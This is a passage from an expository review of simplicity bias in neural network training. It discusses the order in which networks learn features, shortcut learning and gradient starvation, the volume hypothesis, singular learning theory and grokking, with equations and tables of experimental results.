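*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. Some test images matched the averages of a class, or its averages and covariances, but were otherwise as random as possible. If a network uses only low-order statistics, it should classify these images as accurately as real ones. Other test images were real photographs, edited as little as possible to give them the low-order statistics of a different class. A network that relies on those statistics should assign the edited photographs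 to that class.

Early in training, networks behaved in both of these ways. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned over 40 percent of the edited CIFAR-10 photographs to the class whose averages and covariances the edits had given them. If the edits had made no difference, the figure would have been far below 10 percent. Accuracy on images that matched only the averages peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also matched the covariances. On some data sets, networks early in training classified images made of independent random pixels better than real ones. The size of the network made little difference. Belrose and colleagues also found a similar progression in the word-sequence statistics that language models use.

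The circularity objection doesn't apply to these results because the order of a statistic doesn't depend on when a network learns it. If networks had learned edges first, they would have failed on artificial images without edges.

As training continued, accuracy on the artificial images fell again, often below chance, so the loss on them traced a U shape. With handwritten digits, accuracy fell very little. Random images with the same averages and covariances as real digits still look like digits, whereas those matched to CIFAR-10 look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs. The later rise in loss doesn't prove that networks discard what they learned first, because a network that has come to rely on edges may misclassify an image without any, even if it still uses average colours.

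To explain the order, Belrose and colleagues expand the loss around the average input. For a single input $x$ with average $\mu$, the expansion is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \frac{L''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \frac{L'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \dots$$

The first term depends only on the average, the next on the variance, and later terms on higher orders. The denominators grow quickly (2, 6, 24, 120), so high orders barely affect the loss at the start. Training then increases the higher derivatives, probably in roughly the same order. This is a plausible motivation but not a proof, because it assumes the derivatives are well behaved at the start and grow in sequence.

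### Amplitude before phase

Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, separate pairwise from higher-order statistics by breaking each image into waves of light and dark. Each wave has an *amplitude* (its strength) and a *phase* (the position of its bright bands). If an image's statistics are the same at every position, as they roughly are in a patch of fabric, the amplitudes determine all the pairwise correlations, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics. People rely heavily on phase, so an image with the amplitudes of a snake photograph and the phases of a bird photograph looks like a noisy bird.

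Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the two fabrics. When the network began to improve, it did about as well on the swapped patches as on the originals, so it was relying on amplitude. Later it did worse on the swapped patches, because it had begun to use phase. This order, amplitude before phase, has nothing to do with whether the waves are broad or fine.

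Phase alone can be extremely hard to learn. Ricci and colleagues analysed a single neuron that has to distinguish random noise from inputs with the same averages and covariances but altered phases at one frequency. The inputs have $N$ pixels and vary equally in every direction, and the neuron sees each example once. They proved that the neuron learns nothing useful if it takes far fewer than $N^3$ steps, but succeeds with somewhat more than $N^3\log^2 N$.

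The cube arises because the two classes differ only in their fourth-order statistics. A random starting weight vector overlaps with the relevant direction by about $1/\sqrt N$. The loss depends on the fourth power of this overlap, so its slope depends on the third power, which is about $N^{-3/2}$. As with the leap, the number of examples needed grows like 1 over the square of the slope, so it grows like $N^3$, the same as for a leap of 4. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 17 million examples for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and about 1.1 billion for one of 32 by 32.

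Real images don't cause such long delays, and Ricci and colleagues traced the difference to the images' amplitudes. In natural images, a wave's amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so a few broad waves dominate. When the researchers set every amplitude in the fabric patches to the same value, learning started much later. When they kept the natural pattern but gave lace the amplitudes of cotton, the network again had only phase to distinguish the fabrics, but it learned much sooner than with equal amplitudes. The shared amplitudes made the phase information easier to find, even though they contained no information about the class. A deep convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same effect.

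In the theoretical model, a strong wave steepens the slope toward any pattern in its phase. If the variation in the relevant direction grows like $\sqrt N$, the signal in the initial loss is of order $1/N$ instead of $1/N^2$. Ricci and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples the neuron needs then grows only slightly faster than $N$, but they did not calculate one of the terms needed to prove this. The informative phase must also belong to a strong wave. The same fourth-order pattern can therefore be easy or very hard to learn, depending on how strongly the data vary in its direction.

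### The same order without class labels

The same order also appears in networks that aren't trained to classify. *Diffusion models*, which generate images by gradually removing noise, learn by predicting the noise added to real images. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained one on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs without labels. For about the first 1,000 steps, it predicted the noise equally well for real photographs and for random images with the same averages and covariances. After that, it did better on the real ones. A model trained on photographs of faces went through the same sequence.

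A much simpler denoiser, with a single weight vector, provably needs a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, $d$, to learn a pairwise pattern. For a fourth-order pattern, the number grows at least as fast as $d^3$. With 100 inputs, that means a hundred examples for the pairwise pattern and at least a million for the fourth-order one, up to constant factors. But if the strengths of the two patterns are correlated across images, the fourth-order pattern also needs only about $d$ examples. This resembles a staircase function, where learning one term steepens the slope toward the next.

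### Where the measures disagree

Frequency and statistical order can rank the same two tasks differently. Suppose a network receives a single number, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and has to classify it as dark or light. In one task, the range is divided into twenty equal stripes that alternate between dark and light, starting with dark. In the other, the middle half is light and the two outer quarters are dark.

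| | Stripes | Middle band |
|---|---|---|
| Average of dark values | 0.475 | 0.5 |
| Average of light values | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| Variance of dark values | 0.083 | 0.146 |
| Variance of light values | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| Cycles between 0 and 1 | 10 | 1 |

The stripes are easier than the band when features are ranked by statistical order, because the stripes differ in their averages, while the band is visible only in the variances. Ranking them by frequency reverses the order, and the $k^2$ rule suggests that the stripes should take about a hundred times as long to learn as the band.

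Frequency and statistical order can rank tasks differently because a low-order statistic may contain only a small part of the answer. A rule based on the averages can only split the range at a single point, which gets at most 55 percent of the striped values right. In the band task, a rule based on distance from the middle gets every value right. A network might therefore gain a few points of accuracy on the stripes very early, but it should finish learning the band long before the stripes. Here frequency is the better guide to when a network has mostly learned a task. Statistical order is more useful for the single neuron that Refinetti and colleagues studied, because the neuron draws only straight boundaries and frequency hardly distinguishes one from another.

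Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that neither bias is a straightforward generalisation of the other, since the bias towards low frequencies concerns the learned function and the bias towards low-order statistics concerns the data. They suggest that networks may favour whatever patterns are unusually common in their training data, and that nature, or the way people collect data, may produce many patterns with low frequencies and low-order statistics.

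The preference for broad patterns in photographs fits this suggestion, but how common a pattern is can't be the whole explanation. In sparse parity, the hidden rule holds in every example, yet it is very hard to learn. The altered phases in the $N^3$ theorem are also hard to learn, though they are present in every input of one class. And in the experiment with ten sine waves, all the waves spanned the whole range of evenly spaced inputs, yet the network learned the slow ones first.

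Although the measures differ, the calculations behind the kernel eigenvalues, the leap and the $N^3$ theorem all derive training time from the strength of the slope toward a feature the network hasn't learned yet. That strength depends on the data, the architecture and what the network has already learned, so a property of the feature alone won't always predict the order in which features are learned. Predicting the slope before training avoids the circularity of calling a feature easy because the network learned it early, but so far researchers can predict it reliably only for very wide or very simple networks.

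### Protein folding

Biderman and colleagues offer a test case that nobody has explained. It comes from *OpenFold*, in which Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. They trained their version from scratch and examined its predictions during training.

The network seemed to learn the three dimensions of space one after another. Early predictions roughly matched the final predicted shape flattened onto its longest axis. They then spread out into a plane, and later into three dimensions. According to the review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, independent training runs tended to follow a similar progression.

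Biderman and colleagues ask whether any existing theory of simplicity bias could have predicted this. The theory of linear networks looks promising but would need a considerable extension. Linear networks learn the strongest direction in the data first, and a protein's atoms are most spread out along its longest axis. However, the strongest directions in a linear network are the same for the whole data set, and each protein has its own longest axis, so the theory would have to cover a network that finds a different axis for every input.

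Other parts of the learning order fit the idea that common patterns come first. The network learned helices, the most common local structure, before sheets, and sheets before most of the rarer structures. Uncommon types of helix were an exception. The network also learned to predict short fragments accurately sooner than whole proteins. After 1,000 steps, fragments of ten amino acids scored above 50 out of 100 for accuracy, while whole proteins scored below 10. By step 3,000, fragments scored about 90 and whole proteins about 70.

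Recognisable helices and sheets appeared only after the overall shape was largely right, which seems to contradict the progress from small fragments to whole proteins. The software that Ahdritz and colleagues used may partly explain this. It identifies helices and sheets by precise patterns of hydrogen bonds, so it can miss a helix with roughly the right shape but slightly misplaced atoms. The network may have learned approximate helices well before the software could detect them.

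## Does a network still learn the hard feature once an easy one works?

The protein-folding network had to learn all three dimensions, because a flattened protein still has the wrong shape. In other tasks, the easy feature already gives the right answer. Vaintrob and Rimsky predicted that a network will still learn the other solutions in such cases, at least in part. Their network learned both digits and patterns, which fits this prediction. But *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* limits the prediction to solutions of comparable complexity, and doesn't say how much their complexity can differ.

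### Digits joined to photographs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 50,000 images that each joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class the digit was a zero and the photograph showed a car, and in the other the digit was a one and the photograph showed a truck. Either half is enough to determine the label, but a zero is much easier to tell from a one than a car is from a truck. The image classifier GoogLeNet still got 95.4 percent right when trained on the photographs alone.

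To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half among the test images, so that it no longer had anything to do with the label. They scored how well the network still separated the classes, with 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing:

| Network | Photographs shuffled | Digits shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
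| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

All four networks relied on the digit alone, and their confidence hardly changed when the photograph contradicted it. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), a ResNet-18 was trained for 256 passes through a set of similar images, and its answers matched the digits about 99 percent of the time.

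It is hard to tell how much harder a truck is to recognize than the digit 1, so Shah and colleagues also made data out of plain numbers. One number in each input was easy. It was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated the classes. For the hard numbers, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, so separating them took four or six cuts. Any one of the numbers was enough to determine the label. The networks used only the easy number, even when the input also contained 249 hard ones. Without the easy number, networks trained on the same amount of data reached 100 percent accuracy using the hard ones.

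These bands are also hard in the statistical sense. They are symmetric about zero, and Shah and colleagues chose the proportions so that the two classes had equal variances. A network that relies on averages and variances early in training would therefore be unable to use the bands to tell the classes apart.

### Remedies that failed

Shah and colleagues tried most of the standard remedies. On the number data, it made no difference to change the optimiser, the type of neuron or the size of the starting weights, or to add a penalty on large weights or *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, made the image classifiers much harder to fool, but they still did not use the photograph.

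When the easy number was unreliable, a group of ten networks was no more accurate than one, because every network relied on that number and made the same mistakes. When all the numbers were equally hard, separate networks relied on different ones, and a group of ten was about 20 percent more accurate than a single network.

That second result is evidence against Vaintrob and Rimsky's view, because if a network learned every solution of comparable difficulty, separate networks should have learned much the same set. But the test used so little data that a single network reached only about 75 percent accuracy, so it is weak evidence about training with plentiful data.

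Starting with a network that already used the bands helped somewhat. When Shah and colleagues continued training it on data with an easy number added, it kept some of its reliance on the bands but also learned to use the easy number. If they mixed its weights half and half with random ones before this training, it could end up relying on the easy number alone.

Some methods designed for this problem do better. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) adds a training penalty that encourages the network's internal features to be recoverable from its output, and reports that this makes the network use the photographs as well.

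### Gradient starvation

The usual explanation is that once the network has learned the easy feature, too little error remains for it to learn the hard one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this *gradient starvation* and described it for features that differ in how often they occur.

With two classes, the usual classification loss for one example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. This is called the *logistic loss*, and the *margin* $m$ measures how strongly the network's output favours the correct class. The loss pushes the margin up with a strength of

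$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The push is 0.5 at $m=0$, when the network is guessing, 0.12 at $m=2$, and about 0.007 at $m=5$. The training signal for every feature in the example is multiplied by this factor. Once the digit has raised the margin to 5, the signal for learning the photograph is about 75 times weaker than at the start.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a single-layer network has two features that are present in every example, with strengths 3 and 1, so that $m = 3w_1 + w_2$ and both weights start at zero. Under gradient flow,

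$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{3}{1+e^m}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^m}, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{10}{1+e^m}.$$

The margin reaches 5 after about 15 time units, and the weak feature contributes only 0.5 of that. If it were the only feature, it would have contributed 2.6 by then. With the strong feature present, its contribution reaches 2.6 only when the total margin is 26, which takes about 22 billion time units.

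With logistic loss, a network learns the second feature more slowly once the first one works, but it can still learn it. The gradient never reaches zero, and without a penalty on large weights, the margin keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of time. With squared-error loss, the gradient vanishes as soon as the first feature fits the labels exactly, so the second feature gets no further training signal. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues solved, the strong feature didn't slow the learning of the weak one at all, but there the weak feature supplied a part of the output that the strong one could not.

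In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the network's response to the second once training has finished. They prove that this happens in an idealised very wide network with logistic loss and a penalty on large weights, provided that the two features differ in strength and partly overlap in the same examples. The penalty gives training a definite end point, so training for longer would not let the weaker feature catch up in this setting.

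In one demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points with a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used little more than the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training, dropout nor a different optimiser restored the curved boundary.

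Penalizing the size of the network's outputs instead of its weights did work. Very large margins then increase the loss, so the strong feature can't keep growing and the weak one can develop. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, objects that the method needs data in which no single simple feature is perfectly predictive, which would rule out the digits and photographs.

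Starvation may not be the whole explanation for the digits and photographs. Shah and colleagues proved a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one easy number and one hard number. The proof covers only the beginning of training, before any example has reached the margin at which its loss stops changing the weights. Even in that period, the network learns the easy number and not the hard one. Because the hard number averages zero in both classes, the gradient toward using it is tiny at first, and the network reaches nearly perfect accuracy before that changes. A network can therefore fail to learn the hard feature because that learning starts slowly and starvation then keeps it from catching up.

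Their image experiments also ended early by this standard. Training stopped once the loss fell below 0.01. By then, the average push was at most a fiftieth of its starting value. A network trained for much longer might have learned something from the photographs.

### Blocking the easy directions

Yunis's thesis offers some evidence that even much longer training does not make a network rely on the photographs. He trained a small four-layer network on the same images, typically for 2,000 passes through the data, then tested it by swapping either the digits or the photographs between the two classes. Swapping the digits made nearly all of its answers wrong, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect.

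He then looked at the *spectrum* of each weight matrix, which ranks input directions by how strongly the matrix responds to them. In the first layer, the top two directions were digit detectors. He retrained the network from new random weights, barring it from using the top three directions in every layer except the last. After each round of training, he added that network's top three directions to the barred list.

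The next networks learned finer and finer details of the digits. Eventually too little of the digit was left, and they relied on the photographs instead. In late rounds, swapping the photographs made more than 70 percent of the answers wrong. The method used no information about which half of the image was the easy one.

This changes what one can conclude from the original experiment, because a network can learn to use the hard feature, the photograph, while the digit is still in the image. But the late networks used the photograph in place of much of the digit, and their accuracy on new images fell. No round shows ordinary training adding the photograph to a digit detector that already works, as the low-hanging-fruit prior would predict for two solutions of similar difficulty.

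Yunis also checked whether the early networks held information about the photographs without using it. A linear probe trained on the middle layers of five early networks told cars from trucks with 65.1 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for five late ones. The late figure was uncertain by about 4 points, and the probe was large enough to have learned part of the task itself. Still, some information about the photograph probably passes through a network that doesn't use it, as it would even through random weights.

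The optimiser Muon did not help, although in linear networks an idealised version of it learns weak features before strong ones. Barring directions didn't carry over well to larger image classifiers either. On a new set of images, a group of networks trained this way scored 30.4 percent, against 29.8 percent for a group whose members differed only in their random starting weights.

### Available and predictive features

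In most of the cases so far, the easy feature predicts the label perfectly. If it makes mistakes, a better feature can still reduce the error, and a greedy learner should go on to learn that feature. In the earlier example with cars and dogs, a network that relies on the dealer's logo gets 95 percent of the photographs right if the two classes are equally common, and it could use wheels and snouts to classify the rest.

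Shah and colleagues tested a nearly identical setup. They made the easy number uninformative in a tenth of the examples, so that it could predict at most 95 percent of the labels, and added 49 perfectly predictive hard numbers. They searched 180 combinations of training settings to find the one that did best on new data. The resulting networks reached 94 to 95 percent accuracy on test data, and shuffling the easy number reduced their accuracy to chance.

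The networks' accuracy on the training data was 98 to almost 100 percent. They removed most of the remaining error by memorising the training examples that the easy number got wrong. Stronger penalties on large weights prevented this memorising, but the remaining error still did not make the networks learn the bands. Their accuracy stayed at 95 percent on both training and test data, even after 10 million updates.

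*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2023) separates two properties that conflict in this experiment. A feature's *predictivity* is how well it indicates the label, and its *availability* is how readily a network picks it up. For instance, printing the dealer's logo larger should make it more available but no more predictive. Hermann and colleagues generated data in which they could vary the two properties independently, and found that a network can rely more on a more available feature than on a more predictive one.

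In their theory, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units must have such a bias, but a linear one need not. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025), which reviews this work, reports that the bias was stronger in deeper nonlinear networks. Hermann and colleagues also found that, on natural photographs, standard image classifiers rely on incidental features more than the statistics of the data justify. This is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice than experiments on images with digits attached to them.

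### When more data changes the choice

Marty and colleagues treat the choice between features as a problem of compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ images that they already have. You can describe a rule for predicting the labels, then send whatever corrections the rule needs. The total cost in bits is

$$\text{cost} = \text{length of the rule} + N \times \text{average loss per label}.$$

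A simple rule has a low fixed cost, but its mistakes cost something for every label. With enough labels, a longer and more accurate rule becomes cheaper. The switch comes when

$$N = \frac{\text{extra length of the complex rule}}{\text{bits it saves per label}}.$$

Suppose the task is to tell low digits from high ones, and the colour of the digit usually matches the label. Let the colour rule cost 100 bits and the shape rule 4,100, and let shape always give the right answer. (These lengths are invented.) If colour is right 75 percent of the time, each label costs 0.81 bits under the colour rule. For 1,000 images, colour costs 911 bits in total and is much cheaper than shape. For 10,000 images it costs about 8,200, twice as much as shape. The switch comes at about 4,900 images, and later if colour is more reliable:

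| How often colour is right | Bits saved per label by using shape | Images needed before shape is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | 4,900 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 14,000 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 50,000 |
| 100% | 0 | never |

The last row describes the digits joined to photographs. When the easy feature predicts the label perfectly, no amount of data of the same kind makes the hard feature worth learning.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with small networks, training them from scratch for each data set size. They varied how reliable and how complex the features were. The data set sizes at which the theory predicted a switch between features had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks began to rely on a different feature. However, the networks switched gradually and used both features for a while, whereas the theory allows only one at a time.

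In another version, more data led networks to a less robust feature. Shape gave the right label only 85 percent of the time, and the link between colour and label was reversed in half of the data. A network could tell which half an image came from by a column of pixels at its edge, but only if it had memorised 100 different patterns. Networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but with more they learned the patterns and used them to decode the colour. This method would fail on any image with an unfamiliar pattern.

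This account supports the simplicity prior less clearly than it may seem to, because its measure of length is unusual. Nobody can compute the shortest description of a trained network, so Marty and colleagues train networks on larger and larger samples that contain only one useful feature, then add up the extra loss before the network has learned that feature. A rule is "short" if a network learns it from few examples. This measure is closer to Vaintrob and Rimsky's idea of low-hanging fruit than to program length, although it is based on the number of examples rather than training steps.

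The formula also applies to Shah's unreliable easy number. That number is uninformative in a tenth of the examples and perfect in the others, so relying on it adds 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits for the 40,000 training examples. If the seven-band rule needs over 4,000 more bits than the easy one, ignoring the seven-band rule took fewer bits in total. Nobody has measured how many bits it needs, but the figure is plausible for a rule that networks need thousands of examples to learn.

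### What "comparable difficulty" has to mean

If the easy feature predicts the labels perfectly, the network can make progress on the hard one only before it finishes learning the easy one. In the calculation with strengths 3 and 1, the weak feature supplied a tenth of the margin. Two equal features would supply half each, while at strengths of 10 and 1 the weak one would supply about 1 percent. In networks with more layers, the weak feature's share should be even smaller, since features grow exponentially at first and the strong one pulls further ahead. The range of strengths that count as "comparable" may therefore be narrow, and digits and photographs are far outside it.

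A network has longer to learn the hard feature when the easy one is imperfect, because the training signal stays strong on the examples that the easy one gets wrong. But the network can memorise those examples instead. In Shah's experiment there were about 2,000 of them, and the network memorised them rather than learning the hard feature. More data makes memorising harder, since the number of exceptions grows with the data set while the hard rule stays the same. A network is therefore most likely to learn both features when they are close in difficulty, or when the easy one is often wrong and the data set is large. Vaintrob and Rimsky designed their digits and patterns to be about equally hard, so their network's success at learning both is weak evidence that a network would do the same with a pair as unequal as a digit and a truck.

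## Do networks reach simple solutions by their path or because such solutions are more numerous?

The main alternative to the low-hanging-fruit prior explains simple solutions by how numerous they are, not by the path training takes. On this view, far more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one, so almost any method that reaches a low loss will end at a simple solution.

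### Counting weight settings

The earlier example offered a choice between one 15-bit circuit and two 10-bit circuits. In a network of 100 one-bit weights, the single circuit fixes 15 weights, so $2^{85}$ settings contain it. The pair fixes 20, so only $2^{80}$ settings contain it. Drawing settings at random and keeping those that solve the task would therefore produce the single circuit 32 times as often as the pair. Solomonoff's prior gives the same ratio, which here comes from counting alone.

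*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) made this argument for real networks. It relies on a bound from information theory. If $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute the function $f$, and $K(f)$ is an estimate of the length of its shortest description, then

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on $f$. Every extra bit of description lowers the ceiling by the same factor, so complicated functions have to be rare.

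### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether SGD finds functions about as often as random sampling would. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and stopped each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 other images and treated that list, one of about $10^{30}$ possible lists, as the function it had learned. They repeated this a million times from new random weights.

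Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from a *Gaussian process*, a formula that describes infinitely wide random networks, because drawing random networks until enough of them fitted 10,000 images would have taken far too long.

The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 lists that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the random draws, and their frequencies usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The lists produced by the formula for gradient descent in infinitely wide networks accounted for only 65.8 percent of the SGD runs.

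Mingard and colleagues explain the match by the size of each function's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD reaches that function. If the volumes of different functions differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, their basins should differ in roughly the same way, whatever the details of the descent.

This reasoning depends on enormous differences in volume, and the match weakened when the differences shrank. With 20 percent of the training labels randomised, the shared functions accounted for 99.3 percent of the random draws but only 24.3 percent of the training runs. The trained networks also made more than twice as many errors as the random ones.

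The experiment also can't show how a network arrived at its 100 answers, because a compact circuit and a collection of rules of thumb count as the same function if they agree on those images. It is therefore good evidence about which answers networks give on clean data, but it doesn't test Vaintrob and Rimsky's claim about the parts networks are made of.

### Random networks that fit the data

A more direct test is *guess and check*, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. With two classes, random guessing labels all $n$ examples correctly once in $2^n$ tries on average, so the method works only for tiny data sets. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and found that the random networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues, who estimated volumes by another method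 and used much more data, found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as trained ones.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. A random walk flipped a few weights at a time and avoided accuracy levels it had already visited often, which let them estimate how many settings reach even very rare levels. Among the settings that fitted every training image, they looked for the most common test accuracy. These are the results for their basic network, on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing:

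| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap narrows as the data grow, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce. But the ratio of the two networks' errors does not always fall with more data. On digits, the random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It would also be risky to extrapolate from 600 images to the data sets of modern networks.

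How well guess and check generalises also depends on the network's width and depth. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied networks that reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements. They proved that, for several common types of unit, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the training data as the network gets wider. With linear units and suitably scaled weights, it approaches perfect generalisation as the network gets deeper. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

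Solutions that occupy more volume do not necessarily generalise better. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), solutions found with a small data set can occupy the most volume in that data set's loss landscape and still generalise worse than solutions found with more data.

### A very small target

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated how much of weight space gives nearly the same predictions as Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They put the chance that random starting weights would fall in this region at about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Their method is more likely to underestimate the region's volume than to overestimate it, but no plausible correction would make it feasible to find such a model by random guessing.

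The volume argument can still hold despite this, because it depends only on relative sizes. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks that had overfitted their data occupied smaller neighbourhoods than networks that generalised well. They think training probably does not sample weights exactly as a Bayesian would, but they endorse a weaker claim, that the chance of ending in a basin is proportional to its volume.

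If networks reached simple solutions because such solutions are more numerous, the starting weights should have little effect on the result. Das, Beneventano and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) by multiplying the starting weights of an image classifier by different constants. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, every version fitted at least 99.5 percent of the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from about 85 percent for the smallest starting weights to 59 percent for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed this range.

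These networks rescale the signals inside each layer, so multiplying the starting weights by a constant barely changes which functions random weights produce, and random sampling should have given similar accuracy at every scale. The result counts against the volume account for slow, smooth gradient descent. But the spread in accuracy shrank to about 4 points with Adam, a widely used optimiser, and disappeared with a standard, well-tuned SGD recipe that used a higher learning rate and *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. This lack of dependence on the starting scale is compatible with the volume account but doesn't prove it, since the order in which the network learned its circuits could still have shaped the result.

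### Free energy

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives the volume argument a precise form. It describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and revises those probabilities as examples arrive. The probability of a region is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the region's *free energy*. For large $n$,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

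Here $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the average loss at the region's best point, and $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*, which measures how complex the solution is. The learner favours regions with low free energy.

The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how quickly the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases. The volume shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, gave Filan a simple example in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near a minimum is a sum of ten squares, one for each weight, then $\lambda$ is 5. If two of the ten weights have no effect, the loss is a sum of eight squares and $\lambda$ is 4. Making $\varepsilon$ a hundred times smaller cuts the volume by a factor of $10^{10}$ in the first case and $10^8$ in the second.

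Now compare a simple solution with one whose loss is lower by 0.01 and whose $\lambda$ is higher by 10. The complex solution wins when

$$0.01\,n > 10 \log n,$$

which happens from about $n=9{,}100$. The switch is abrupt. At 8,000 examples the odds favour the simple solution by about 19,000 to 1, and at 10,000 they favour the complex one by about 2,700 to 1.

A Bayesian learner therefore also moves from simple solutions to complex ones, in jumps, as it gets more data. We can't choose between the two views just from seeing a network learn easy things before hard ones.

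The formula may not describe SGD, though. It describes how the Bayesian learner changes as the number of examples grows, whereas a network often trains for a long time on a fixed data set. The Bayesian learner can also shift its probability to a distant region regardless of what lies between, while SGD can only follow the local slope. Murfet told Filan that applying the Bayesian theory to SGD has no rigorous justification.

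He and his colleagues looked for such jumps anyway, in language models with about 3 million weights. They found that training went through four or five distinct stages, most of them hard to spot from the loss curve alone. This is encouraging for the theory, but networks that move from saddle to saddle also learn in stages.

Vaintrob himself doubts that the formula describes even Bayesian learning in networks of realistic size. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that it holds when the data grow without limit while the number of weights stays fixed, and that networks with many weights may need an impractical amount of data before it applies. He cites an analysis of modular addition in which the free energy depends mainly on a fixed contribution from each neuron, not on the basin around any one solution. He still values the measurements of $\lambda$ that the theory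 inspired.

### Grokking

Grokking, a network's late switch from memorising its training data to using a general rule, looks like the hardest case for the greedy view to explain. Vaintrob and Rimsky expected training to refine a strategy that already works, but in grokking the network replaces it with a different one.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the volume view to explain grokking in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They treat the memorising and general solutions as two basins with almost no loss. The term $nL$ is then about the same for both, and the general solution is favoured because its $\lambda$ is lower. They derived formulas for $\lambda$ in small networks whose units square their inputs. In a typical solution to addition modulo $p$, each working neuron adds $(3p-1)/2$ to $\lambda$, or 88 when $p$ is 59, so a solution that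 needs fewer distinct neurons counts as simpler. Estimates of $\lambda$ during training also tracked the start of generalisation. Cullen and colleagues note that comparing $\lambda$ ranks the basins, but that the timing of the move between them depends on the optimiser.

Researchers disagree about whether general or memorising solutions fill more of weight space. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) cites estimates that general solutions fill much more, even though networks stay among memorising solutions for a long time during training. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) proposes that memorising solutions fill more, because there are many ways to store a table, while a circuit that adds angles needs precise settings. The estimates deserve more weight than this informal argument. But if the estimates are right, the long delay means that volume may not predict where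 a network spends most of its training.

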